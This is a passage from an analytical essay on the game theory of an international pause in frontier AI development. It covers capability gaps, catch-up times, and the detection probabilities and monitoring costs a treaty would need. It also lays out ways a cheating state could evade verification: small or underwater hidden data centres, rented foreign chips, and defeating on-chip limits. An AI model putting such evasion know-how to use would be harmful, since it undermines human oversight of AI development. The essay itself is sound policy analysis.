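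Some reports put the gap much lower. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that a Stanford report had found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. Such percentages don't translate directly into time. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 was about 5 per cent ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI measured the frontier's average pace at 14 points a year, so that difference represents about six months of progress.

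The measured gap also depends on the test. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test of software engineering, but 36 points behind on a test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train for public tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results often overstate how useful systems are in practice.

A lead measured in months can also shrink when the capability gap doesn't. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months, so the frontier was probably moving faster than that in 2026. In the catch-up formula, a halted coalition's time ahead depends on the size of the capability gap relative to the outsider's own research and diffusion. A drop from seven months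 to four therefore doesn't prove that the coalition would have less time.

### Distillation and computing power

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way AI capabilities spread, though the evidence for its importance is indirect. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

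The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain this weakness. Public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, which would leave a distiller little to copy. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was six months behind overall. None of this shows what share of Chinese progress depends on American models.

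It is uncertain whether the gap widens or narrows after the summer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months.

Epoch AI's estimates for single training runs give some support to Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months. xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) used about 24 times as much computing power as GPT-4 (March 2023), which is one doubling every six months. But GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, used only about three times as much as GPT-4, and a developer's largest training run is not a reliable measure of its total stock of chips. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) used about 3 per cent as much as Grok 4, close to the 1.7 per cent in Gan's main case. However, Epoch AI marks its estimates for both models as speculative,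 and they don't cover the computing power each side spends on experiments.

Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4 had 22 months earlier, and it was trained with a fifth of the computing power. Some of that gain may have come through diffusion. The comparison suggests that limits on chips would slow an outsider but not stop it.

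### What would break the estimate

Outsiders could close the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stealing a model halfway between the two sides would cut the 12 months in the example to about eight, and stealing the coalition's best model would cut them to zero. A stolen model normally becomes outdated as its developer moves on, but during a halt it would remain at the frontier. The chance of a theft also grows the longer the halt lasts. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and researchers to improve it, so a coalition that discovered the theft and restarted could pull ahead again.

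An outsider beyond the United States and China can start from the best open-weight model, so it may not need to steal anything. AISI points out that developers can't recall weights once they have released them. The outsider would begin only a few months behind the coalition, but it might lack the computing power to continue.

If a breakthrough of its own raised the outsider's research speed fivefold, the 12 months would fall to a little over four. The minimum speed at which a slowing coalition keeps its lead would rise in the same proportion. A change in the outsider's policy could have a similar effect. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build AGI. If a halt by their rivals changed their minds, they could put far more computing power into frontier research.

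AI that does AI research would help the outsider most if the coalition halted late. In Gan's model, research becomes ten times as productive as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. The 12-month estimate is for a halt at the beginning of this period, when the gap is so narrow that the outsider's research becomes only about 14 per cent more productive while closing it. If the coalition halted halfway up the capability scale, a six-month lead would correspond to a gap more than five times as wide, and the outsider's research would become about twice as productive while closing it. If the outsider could rent or steal the coalition's AI to do its research, it would have that productivity from the first day.

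## How much detection a halt needs

A signatory that secretly resumes development needs months to catch up with the frontier. If the other side finds out early enough, it can restart and stay ahead. The response window is the time it has to find out, which equals the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. The detection probability is the chance of discovering the secret development within that window. How high this probability must be depends on what each side could gain by cheating.

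### The detection condition

Suppose that a discovered breakout ends the halt and puts both sides back in the race, so the cheat gets R. A breakout that stays hidden for long enough pays T. If the detection probability is d, breaking out is worth (1 − d)T + dR on average. Complying is worth C, and is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2, a detection probability of one half is enough to sustain the halt. The only punishment is the race that both sides would have had without an agreement.

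If C already exceeds T, as in the assurance game, the threshold is below zero. A party that expects its rival to comply then has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Inspections can still help by giving each side reason to expect the other to comply.

The formula also assumes that discovery cancels the cheat's whole head start. If the cheat in the example kept enough of it to get 2.5 instead of 2, the required probability would rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

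Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the same point using the cheat's chance of winning the race that follows a breakout. They put this chance near one half if the other side detects the breakout quickly, and much higher if it doesn't. In their main example, described earlier, the limit on this chance is 0.74. If an undetected breakout always wins and a detected one leads to an even race, staying within that limit requires a detection probability of at least 52 per cent. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, instead of 1.5 times, the requirement rises to 89 per cent.

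### Paying for detection

In Gan's model of a US–Chinese agreement, detection costs money, and both countries must be willing to pay for it. One country leads the other by six months. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each pays ηm in advance, where η is the price of one unit of monitoring. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or advance in secret.

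If one of them advances, inspectors find out at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is

1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>.

After a finding, the country that complied restarts, and both get R. (This requires R to be higher than S for that country, or it would rather keep waiting.)

Putting this probability into the detection condition gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

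m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

A more tempting breakout raises ξ, and a shorter window means findings must come faster. A country will give up at most its whole gain from cooperating, so m can't exceed (C − R)/η. An agreement is possible only if, for both countries, the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full control over AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful breakout is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. Similar calculations give C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

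The halt needs a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Reaching that within a 12-month window requires a detection rate of 0.032 a month, at which a breakout would go undiscovered for 31 months on average. With η set at 27, as in Gan, this monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

An attempted breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent chance of failure deters cheating only because a government that cheats gives up a good agreement for a gamble. It offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or values victory more than Gan assumes. Reducing the success rate to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the maximum that either country would pay for. Even at that maximum, about half of breakouts would succeed.

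How much of this risk to accept is a political decision. An article in War on the Rocks compares it to the nuclear test-ban talks, in which the two sides disagreed about the number of inspections. Each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive verification.

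### Why the agreement runs out

The detection probability needed stays at 32 per cent throughout the pause, but inspectors have less and less time to achieve it. Both countries keep acquiring chips while they pause, so a follower that breaks out later catches up sooner. Gan's figures for a planned pause of 36 months show the effect:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Value of the agreement after this cost |
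|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. The agreement is worth slightly more than that at month 18 and less at month 24. The two are equal at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that date, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

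An inspection standard that works at the start can fail later for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to discover any breakout within a year. If a country breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the country overtook the frontier more than a month before they discovered the breakout.

The last date on which the agreement holds is sensitive to almost everything in the model:

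| Change to the main case | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower's own research is about three times as fast | 2.5 |
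| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never starts |

At half the monitoring cost, the length of the pause sets the limit. After month 31.8, a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned restart, so a breakout no longer yields T. Agreeing on shorter pauses may therefore also reduce the need for detection. If a pause ends before a cheat can catch up, the leader is still ahead when it restarts, even if nobody detected the cheating. However, the cheat would have narrowed the gap, so the next pause would start with a shorter window.

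Countries that are more alike need more monitoring. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as many findings per month as in the main case. At the normal price, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. At half the price, the agreement can begin, and it needs a window of only 3.45 months.

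If the two countries are also equally capable, a cheat has no gap to close and is ahead from the first day. Gan then measures the window by how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the normal price. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, the agreement holds until month 22.8.

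### Chosen inputs

The date of 18.9 months follows from numbers that nobody has measured, so it is not a forecast. Gan chose the value of survival and control, the three catastrophe probabilities, the development costs and the price of monitoring, and states that no evidence guides the first two. Gan also held the leader's temptation to cheat constant by assuming that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the date can move earlier, to month 12.4.

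The detection a halt needs depends on the values assumed. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the payoffs become T = 6.4, C = 4.3 and R = 2.2. The detection probability needed then rises from 32 to 50 per cent, and the agreement ends around month 11. Matched safety research would have the opposite effect, by making cooperation more valuable.

The model also assumes that a cheater wins once it passes the frozen frontier, although in Gan's own simulation the leader can restart and still finish first. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms. False alarms would sometimes restart the race when nobody had cheated, which would lower the value of complying.

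Even after both countries have signed and paid for inspections, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### Inspection games and the price of transparency

The theory of inspection is older than AI. In an inspection game, one party decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. Gan writes that Avenhaus and Canty (1996) used such games to study guaranteed detection, the timing of inspections and deterrence.

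In an inspection game, unlike in Gan's, the inspector can decide each time whether to inspect. Take Gan's payoffs and suppose that inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.04 and always discovers a breakout. If the other country always complied, the inspector would gain nothing from inspecting and would stop. The other country would then cheat, and inspections would become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose randomly. The inspector checks 32 per cent of the time, which makes the other country indifferent between cheating and complying. The other country cheats 10 per cent of the time, which makes the inspector indifferent too, because a discovery raises the inspector's payoff by 0.4 (from S to R), and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 0.4 equals the 0.04 lost by inspecting.

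Cheating disappears if the inspector can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 32 per cent of the time. The two countries in Gan's model do something similar by paying for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat. A real agreement would need permanent inspectors with a fixed budget, because governments lose interest in inspections that never find anything.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) give a different reason why arms control is rare. The transparency that assures a rival of compliance can also threaten the security of the country that provides it. For AI, a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and an inspector with access to a training run might learn how to copy it. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their draft treaty could leak sensitive information.

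Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. In the model, adding the damage that inspections do to a country's security has the same effect as raising that cost. The agreement can't start if η is above 47, so security damage about three quarters as large as each country's inspection cost would be enough to prevent it. More inspections would then make matters worse, because they would add to the damage.

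Some technical proposals aim to verify compliance without exposing sensitive information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a scheme with special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that checks computations without revealing their content. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until such a system exists, inspectors would have to rely more on physical access, which makes Coe and Vaynman's objection stronger.

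### Finding a hidden data centre

A cheat could use chips in a declared data centre, where inspectors would look for forbidden work, or chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. Inspectors can watch a known facility and, in the worst case, cut its power. New chips are also fairly easy to follow, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

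Size matters most for finding an undeclared facility. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

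These figures apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. If a state actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They also tried to put a limit on the number of hidden chips by counting those that can be traced. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million. A comment on *additional research for plan a* reports a similar median estimate for a secret project's computing power in the Plan A scenario, 1.5 million H100 equivalents before any allowance for detection.

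Power use is harder to hide than chips, but a state could still conceal it. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. They also list spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as sources of evidence that don't depend on satellite imagery.

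A state could also hide a data center under water or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training with 100,000 H100 equivalents under water is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. That maintenance might expose the site even if its construction didn't. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and a state could disguise their construction as mining.

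Spreading a training run over many small sites looks less promising as a way to cheat. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI's own draft treaty depends on this being true, so an independent test would be useful.

### From size to speed

All this evidence is about whether a site of a given size can stay hidden. Gan's model depends on how quickly inspectors would find it, and none of these studies gives a time. The next table shows what different detection times would imply with Gan's payoffs, excluding the cost of monitoring.

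| Chance of discovering a breakout within a year | Shortest response window that still deters it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 months |
| 20% | 21 months |
| 32% | 12 months |
| 50% | 6.6 months |
| 80% | 2.9 months |
| 95% | 1.5 months |

If intelligence services had a four-in-five chance of finding a large secret project within a year, they could protect an agreement even between near equals. With a one-in-five chance, the agreement in Gan's main case would fail on the first day.

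A cheat can also choose the size of its project. Using fewer chips slows progress, but perhaps not by much. With a six-month lead and the simple catch-up formula, a follower that uses a tenth of its chips needs about 19 months to catch up instead of 12, because most of its progress still comes from diffusion. Inspectors would have longer to find the project, so they could deter it with a discovery rate about 39 per cent lower. If using a tenth of the chips reduces the discovery rate by much more than that, the smaller project is the better way to cheat. The satellite test suggests that it could, at least around 10 megawatts. This calculation assumes that a small secret team learns from the frontier as fast as a whole national programme, which favours the cheat.

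### How much computing power a breakout needs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took considerably fewer. Much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家.

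A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is small enough to be hard for an inspector to detect. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would finish the run in a month, and 10,000 would take nine and a half months. A site just large enough for satellites to recognise could finish it within Gan's 12-month window.

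The figure also affects where a treaty should set its compute threshold. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but would require a licence from 10<sup>25</sup>. The ban would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic now recommends 10<sup>25</sup> as the threshold for regulating large developers. Scher and colleagues propose allowing at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites. With that many chips, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about five years.

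LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A is especially vulnerable because it would publish all AI research on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use it. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

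There are other reasons not to treat 10<sup>26</sup> as the amount of computing power a breakout needs. It covers only the training of a finished model, but a developer also uses computing power for experiments and failed attempts. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a cheat without its methods would need more computing power. A breakout also has to go beyond the frozen frontier, which is harder than reproducing it.

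The number of chips needed is also likely to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that pace, what takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into algorithms for this reason. Gan's model leaves out this decline by assuming that one unit of monitoring finds as much at the end of the pause as at the beginning. If inspectors also have to look for smaller and smaller sites, detection takes more monitoring while the window shrinks, and the agreement ends sooner than Gan calculates.

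### Hardware that makes a breakout less useful

A coalition can make breakouts slower or less rewarding instead of finding them faster. The most drastic option that Scher and colleagues consider is to dismantle the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country would then take perhaps a decade or more to build what it needs for superintelligence. With a window of ten years, Gan's formula requires only a tenth of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would also end the safe uses of AI.

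A freeze on the number of chips would be milder. The window in Gan's model would then stop shrinking, so monitoring that is sufficient at the start would remain sufficient. The forecaster Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for letting the stock of chips grow. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that he compares this stock to dry tinder, because developers could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the rules broke down. The post suggests a version of Plan A that limits computing power more and algorithms less, which it says might also be easier to enforce.

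Aarne and Petrie propose building the limits into the chips. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done or block certain uses. If an agreement relies only on proof, a breakout is easy to start and easy to notice. Everyone still has unrestricted chips, so discovering one could set off a very fast race. If the agreement relies on blocking, a country first has to defeat the processors, which should be slow if it means opening chips one at a time.

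The second kind also has a weakness. If one country finds a software flaw that unlocks many chips at once, its lead grows quickly because its rivals' chips stay restricted. Refusal makes a successful breakout rarer, but it may raise T in the detection condition for a country that manages one.

Testing new chips at random would make large-scale tampering during production risky. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one chip in a thousand, which would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. At that rate, a country that compromised about 380 chips would face the 32 per cent risk of detection that deters a breakout with Gan's payoffs. A country that needed only a hundred would face a risk of about 10 per cent. The tests would also not cover the millions of existing chips that lack such processors.

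### An outsider that never signed

The detection condition doesn't apply to an outsider that never joined the halt, because the outsider has no agreement to comply with. The coalition still needs information about the outsider to decide how long it can stay halted before it must restart.

It can't get that information by looking for illegal activity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes how Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries, which American law currently allows. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Even if these newer chips were only as fast as H100s, 15,000 of them could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over six months. Counting only the chips on an outsider's own territory would miss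 these rented chips.

Chips are also only part of the estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The research and computing figures would help a coalition judge how fast a developer is moving, but outsiders can't see them unless the developer cooperates. Outsiders also need a developer's cooperation to see pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures after OpenAI had published its own and proposed common limits based on them. A developer could improve its models without lowering their loss, because loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning,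 the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

Without the outsider's cooperation, the coalition has to rely mainly on the models the outsider releases. Tests like those by CAISI can show what such a model can do, which gives a minimum for the outsider's capability on the day of release. The tests don't cover models the outsider has kept back, and it has a reason to keep its best model secret if it knows the coalition will restart development when it comes too close.

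Uncertainty shortens the halt even if the estimate is right on average. Suppose the coalition expects the outsider to catch up after 12 months, with a standard error of three months, and will accept a 10 per cent chance of being overtaken. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it has to resume development after about eight months. If restarting takes a month, it has to decide after about seven. With a standard error of one month, it would not have to resume until nearly month 11. Better intelligence about an outsider can therefore lengthen the halt by months, even though it does not slow the outsider.

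Restarting too early also does harm. The coalition gives up months of its halt for no benefit, and the outsider can again learn from the coalition's new models.

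## Slow detection and mistrust between developers

The last section was about detecting a developer that has secretly resumed work. Detection also matters when a developer stops, because its restraint ends the danger only if its rival learns of it and stops too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how the outcome depends on how quickly the rival learns this and on how much the developers trust each other. The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

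### When developers would stop

Two identical developers start with equal capability and advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A developer's profit rises with its own capability, falls with its rival's, and continues after it stops advancing. The more advanced developer's capability determines the risk of disaster, which lasts as long as either developer is still advancing. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

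A developer that continues a little longer raises all its later profits by some percentage, but risks losing them all. If an equally advanced rival has just stopped, continuing is worthwhile until the hazard (the chance of that loss per unit of time) rises to match the rate of gain.

If developers immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past this point in any equilibrium. Once one stops there, the other has no reason to continue, so each knows it can end the race by stopping. Continuing can't be better, because the extra profit would not cover the risk even if the rival went no further. The last developer to stop goes at least as far as a monopolist would, meaning a developer whose rival never started.

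In one of the paper's examples, taking its unit of time as a year, progress increases the value of a developer's market at a rate of 0.3 a year and adds another 0.5 by winning customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches the total gain of 0.8 after ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.5 years. If the two developers could bind themselves to stop together, neither would win customers from the other, and they would weigh the hazard against only the 0.3.

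| When development ends | Years | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit (monopolist) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Stopping point (level rivals) | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both developers stop after 3.5 years. Between year 1 and year 3.5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect monitoring doesn't help, because either would carry on if it saw the other stop. After 3.5 years the game becomes an assurance game, and how quickly each developer learns what the other is doing starts to matter.

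### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at an average rate of ω per year, so the mean delay is 1/ω years. Until then, the developer that stopped loses ground and the hazard continues.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example begins at the stopping point. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in any year of development. A developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and it discounts future profit at 0.1. The payoffs, in years of current profit, are:

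| Course of play | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/0.1 | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) | 1.18 |
| Stop beside a rival that never stops | 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.74 |

A developer that stops first, against a rival that will stop when it hears the news, gets

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35).

This is 9.1 with a mean delay of one month, 4.7 with one year, and 1.18 with 15 years, which is no better than racing. With even longer delays, a developer that expects its rival to race until the rival hears of a stop will race too. Endless racing, which makes disaster certain, is then an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too.

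The limit of 15 years is long because racing is so dangerous in this example. If developers discounted the future at 0.5 a year and the hazard was barely above 0.5, the limit would be one year. Even within that year, rivals would probably notice that a leading developer had stopped releasing better models, though they might suspect it of withholding some. Slow detection alone is unlikely to keep two developers racing if each is sure that the other would respond.

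With faster news, each developer is tempted to stop second. When the mean delay is one month, a developer that races until it hears that its rival has stopped gets 9.6, compared with 9.1 for stopping first, so each may hold out in the hope that the other stops first. But each month in which both hold out lowers their payoffs by about 0.6, more than the 0.5 that either could gain by stopping second. That gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay, while the loss from a month of waiting stays the same, so developers have less reason to hold out as the delay gets shorter.

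Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper bound on how far developers overshoot the stopping point on average, whichever equilibrium they play. With the figures above, the bound is about five months of development if news takes a week to arrive on average, and about two weeks if it takes a day. The actual overshoot may be much smaller. The result gives no limit for mean delays longer than about 20 days.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

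Each developer may also fear that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it need not be irrational. A developer that estimated the hazard at 0.3 a year instead of 1 would also carry on, because its gain of 0.5 would exceed 0.3.

Let p be the probability that the rival would stop too. With a mean delay of one month, stopping first is worth 9.1 if the rival responds and 0.74 if it never does. Racing is worth 1.18, so stopping first is better on average if p is above 5 per cent.

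Stopping together on an agreed date requires much more trust, because each developer can secretly race on until it hears that the other has stopped. If the rival did stop, this costs the developer 0.4 (9.6 instead of 10). If the rival never stops, it saves 0.44 (1.18 instead of 0.74). Stopping on the agreed date is therefore better only if p is above 52 per cent. The same calculations for other delays give:

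| Mean delay of news | Trust needed to go first | Trust needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 36% | 7% |
| 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 1 year | 11% | 12% |
| 6 months | 8% | 18% |
| 1 month | 5% | 52% |
| 1 week | 5% | 82% |

With a delay of two years, the outcome depends on the level of trust, p. If p is below 9 per cent, both developers race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, one developer would rather stop first than race forever, so racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium. Two developers of the kind that would stop may still both keep racing, but the probability that they do so forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds at this threshold to the odds at p. This upper limit is 24 per cent if p is 30 per cent, and 4 per cent if p is 50 per cent.

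Faster detection can first prevent an early stop and then make it possible again. When p is 10 per cent, both developers can stop together if the delay is two years. If the delay is between about 10 and 18 months, developers lose so little by waiting for confirmation that the joint stop fails, but the response to a first stop is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so both race forever. If the delay is below about 10 months, stopping first is worth the risk.

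The trust levels in this example are low because the danger is extreme. Its numbers also break one of the paper's conditions, that the discount rate exceed 0.25 (the difference between 0.5 and 0.25), but the formulas used here don't depend on that condition. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, which satisfy all the conditions, going first requires a p of 27 per cent even if news is instant. The harmful range of delays also appears at a higher level of trust, running from about 15 to 20 months for developers that are two-thirds sure of each other.

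### A coalition that goes first

An outsider has not agreed to a date for stopping, so a coalition that wants it to stop has to go first. Fudenberg and Koh use a single detection rate for both developers, but the two columns of the table depend on different kinds of detection. The case for going first depends on how soon the outsider learns that the coalition has stopped, while the temptation to race past an agreed date depends on how soon a developer learns what its rival is doing. A coalition that goes first can therefore improve its position by making its own halt easy to see, for example by letting the outsider's inspectors into its data centres, which speeds up the outsider's response in a way that better intelligence about the outsider would not.

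If the outsider is certain never to stop, fast news doesn't help the coalition, which gets 0.74 by stopping and 1.18 by racing. Stopping doesn't lower the hazard, because an equally advanced outsider keeps advancing. It would lower the hazard if each active developer added to it, a case Fudenberg and Koh consider in an appendix. With the payoffs above, the coalition would stop alone if its own development added more than 0.5 a year to the hazard.

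### Leads, restarts and dangerous products

The two developers are level in the model, but a real coalition may be ahead. If the hazard comes only from pushing the frontier forward, a coalition that stops while ahead faces no danger until the outsider catches up. With the main example's figures, a catch-up time of about eight months is enough to make stopping better than racing forever, even if the outsider never stops. The coalition would gain eight months of safe profits, but the danger would return once the outsider passed it, so the halt would only postpone a disaster.

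Stops in the model are also permanent, while a real coalition could restart. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit no longer holds if developers can restart. Threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the stopping point, or support a joint stop well before it.

A coalition that can restart can also use a halt to learn whether an outsider would stop too. Suppose p starts at 50 per cent, news takes a month on average in each direction, and an outsider willing to stop does so as soon as it hears of the halt. If the coalition has not heard after six months that the outsider has stopped, p will have fallen below 2 per cent. With average delays of six months, p would still be 42 per cent. Fast detection would therefore limit the losses from a failed attempt, an advantage that the model does not include.

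The third assumption is that the danger comes from developing AI, not using it, so the danger disappears when both developers stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a developer then compares its gain with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the first example, where the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, this ratio stays below 0.4 while the gain from advancing is 0.8, so the upper limit disappears. Adding a constant danger to the hazard would make restraint even less attractive, because developers who already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

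### Why information can raise or lower the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that developers in a one-shot race take the most care when nobody knows anyone's capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, fast news of a rival's stop usually lowers the danger. The two results concern different information. A developer that learns a rival's capability can see how much it could gain by cutting precautions, and in a one-shot race nobody can later reward a rival for being careful. When news of a stop arrives quickly, a developer can still stop too, knowing that its rival has already held back.

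Knowing each other's capabilities can also help developers sustain restraint when they have time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, hidden capabilities let a developer build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes restraint harder to sustain. *Information Hazards in AI Races* and Jensen and colleagues both note that even in a one-shot race, openness raises the danger only if a small advantage is likely to decide the outcome.

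A safety warning can discourage a rival from racing and also give it a reason to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. The proof makes racing look riskier to a rival. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests to the rival that it is falling behind. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

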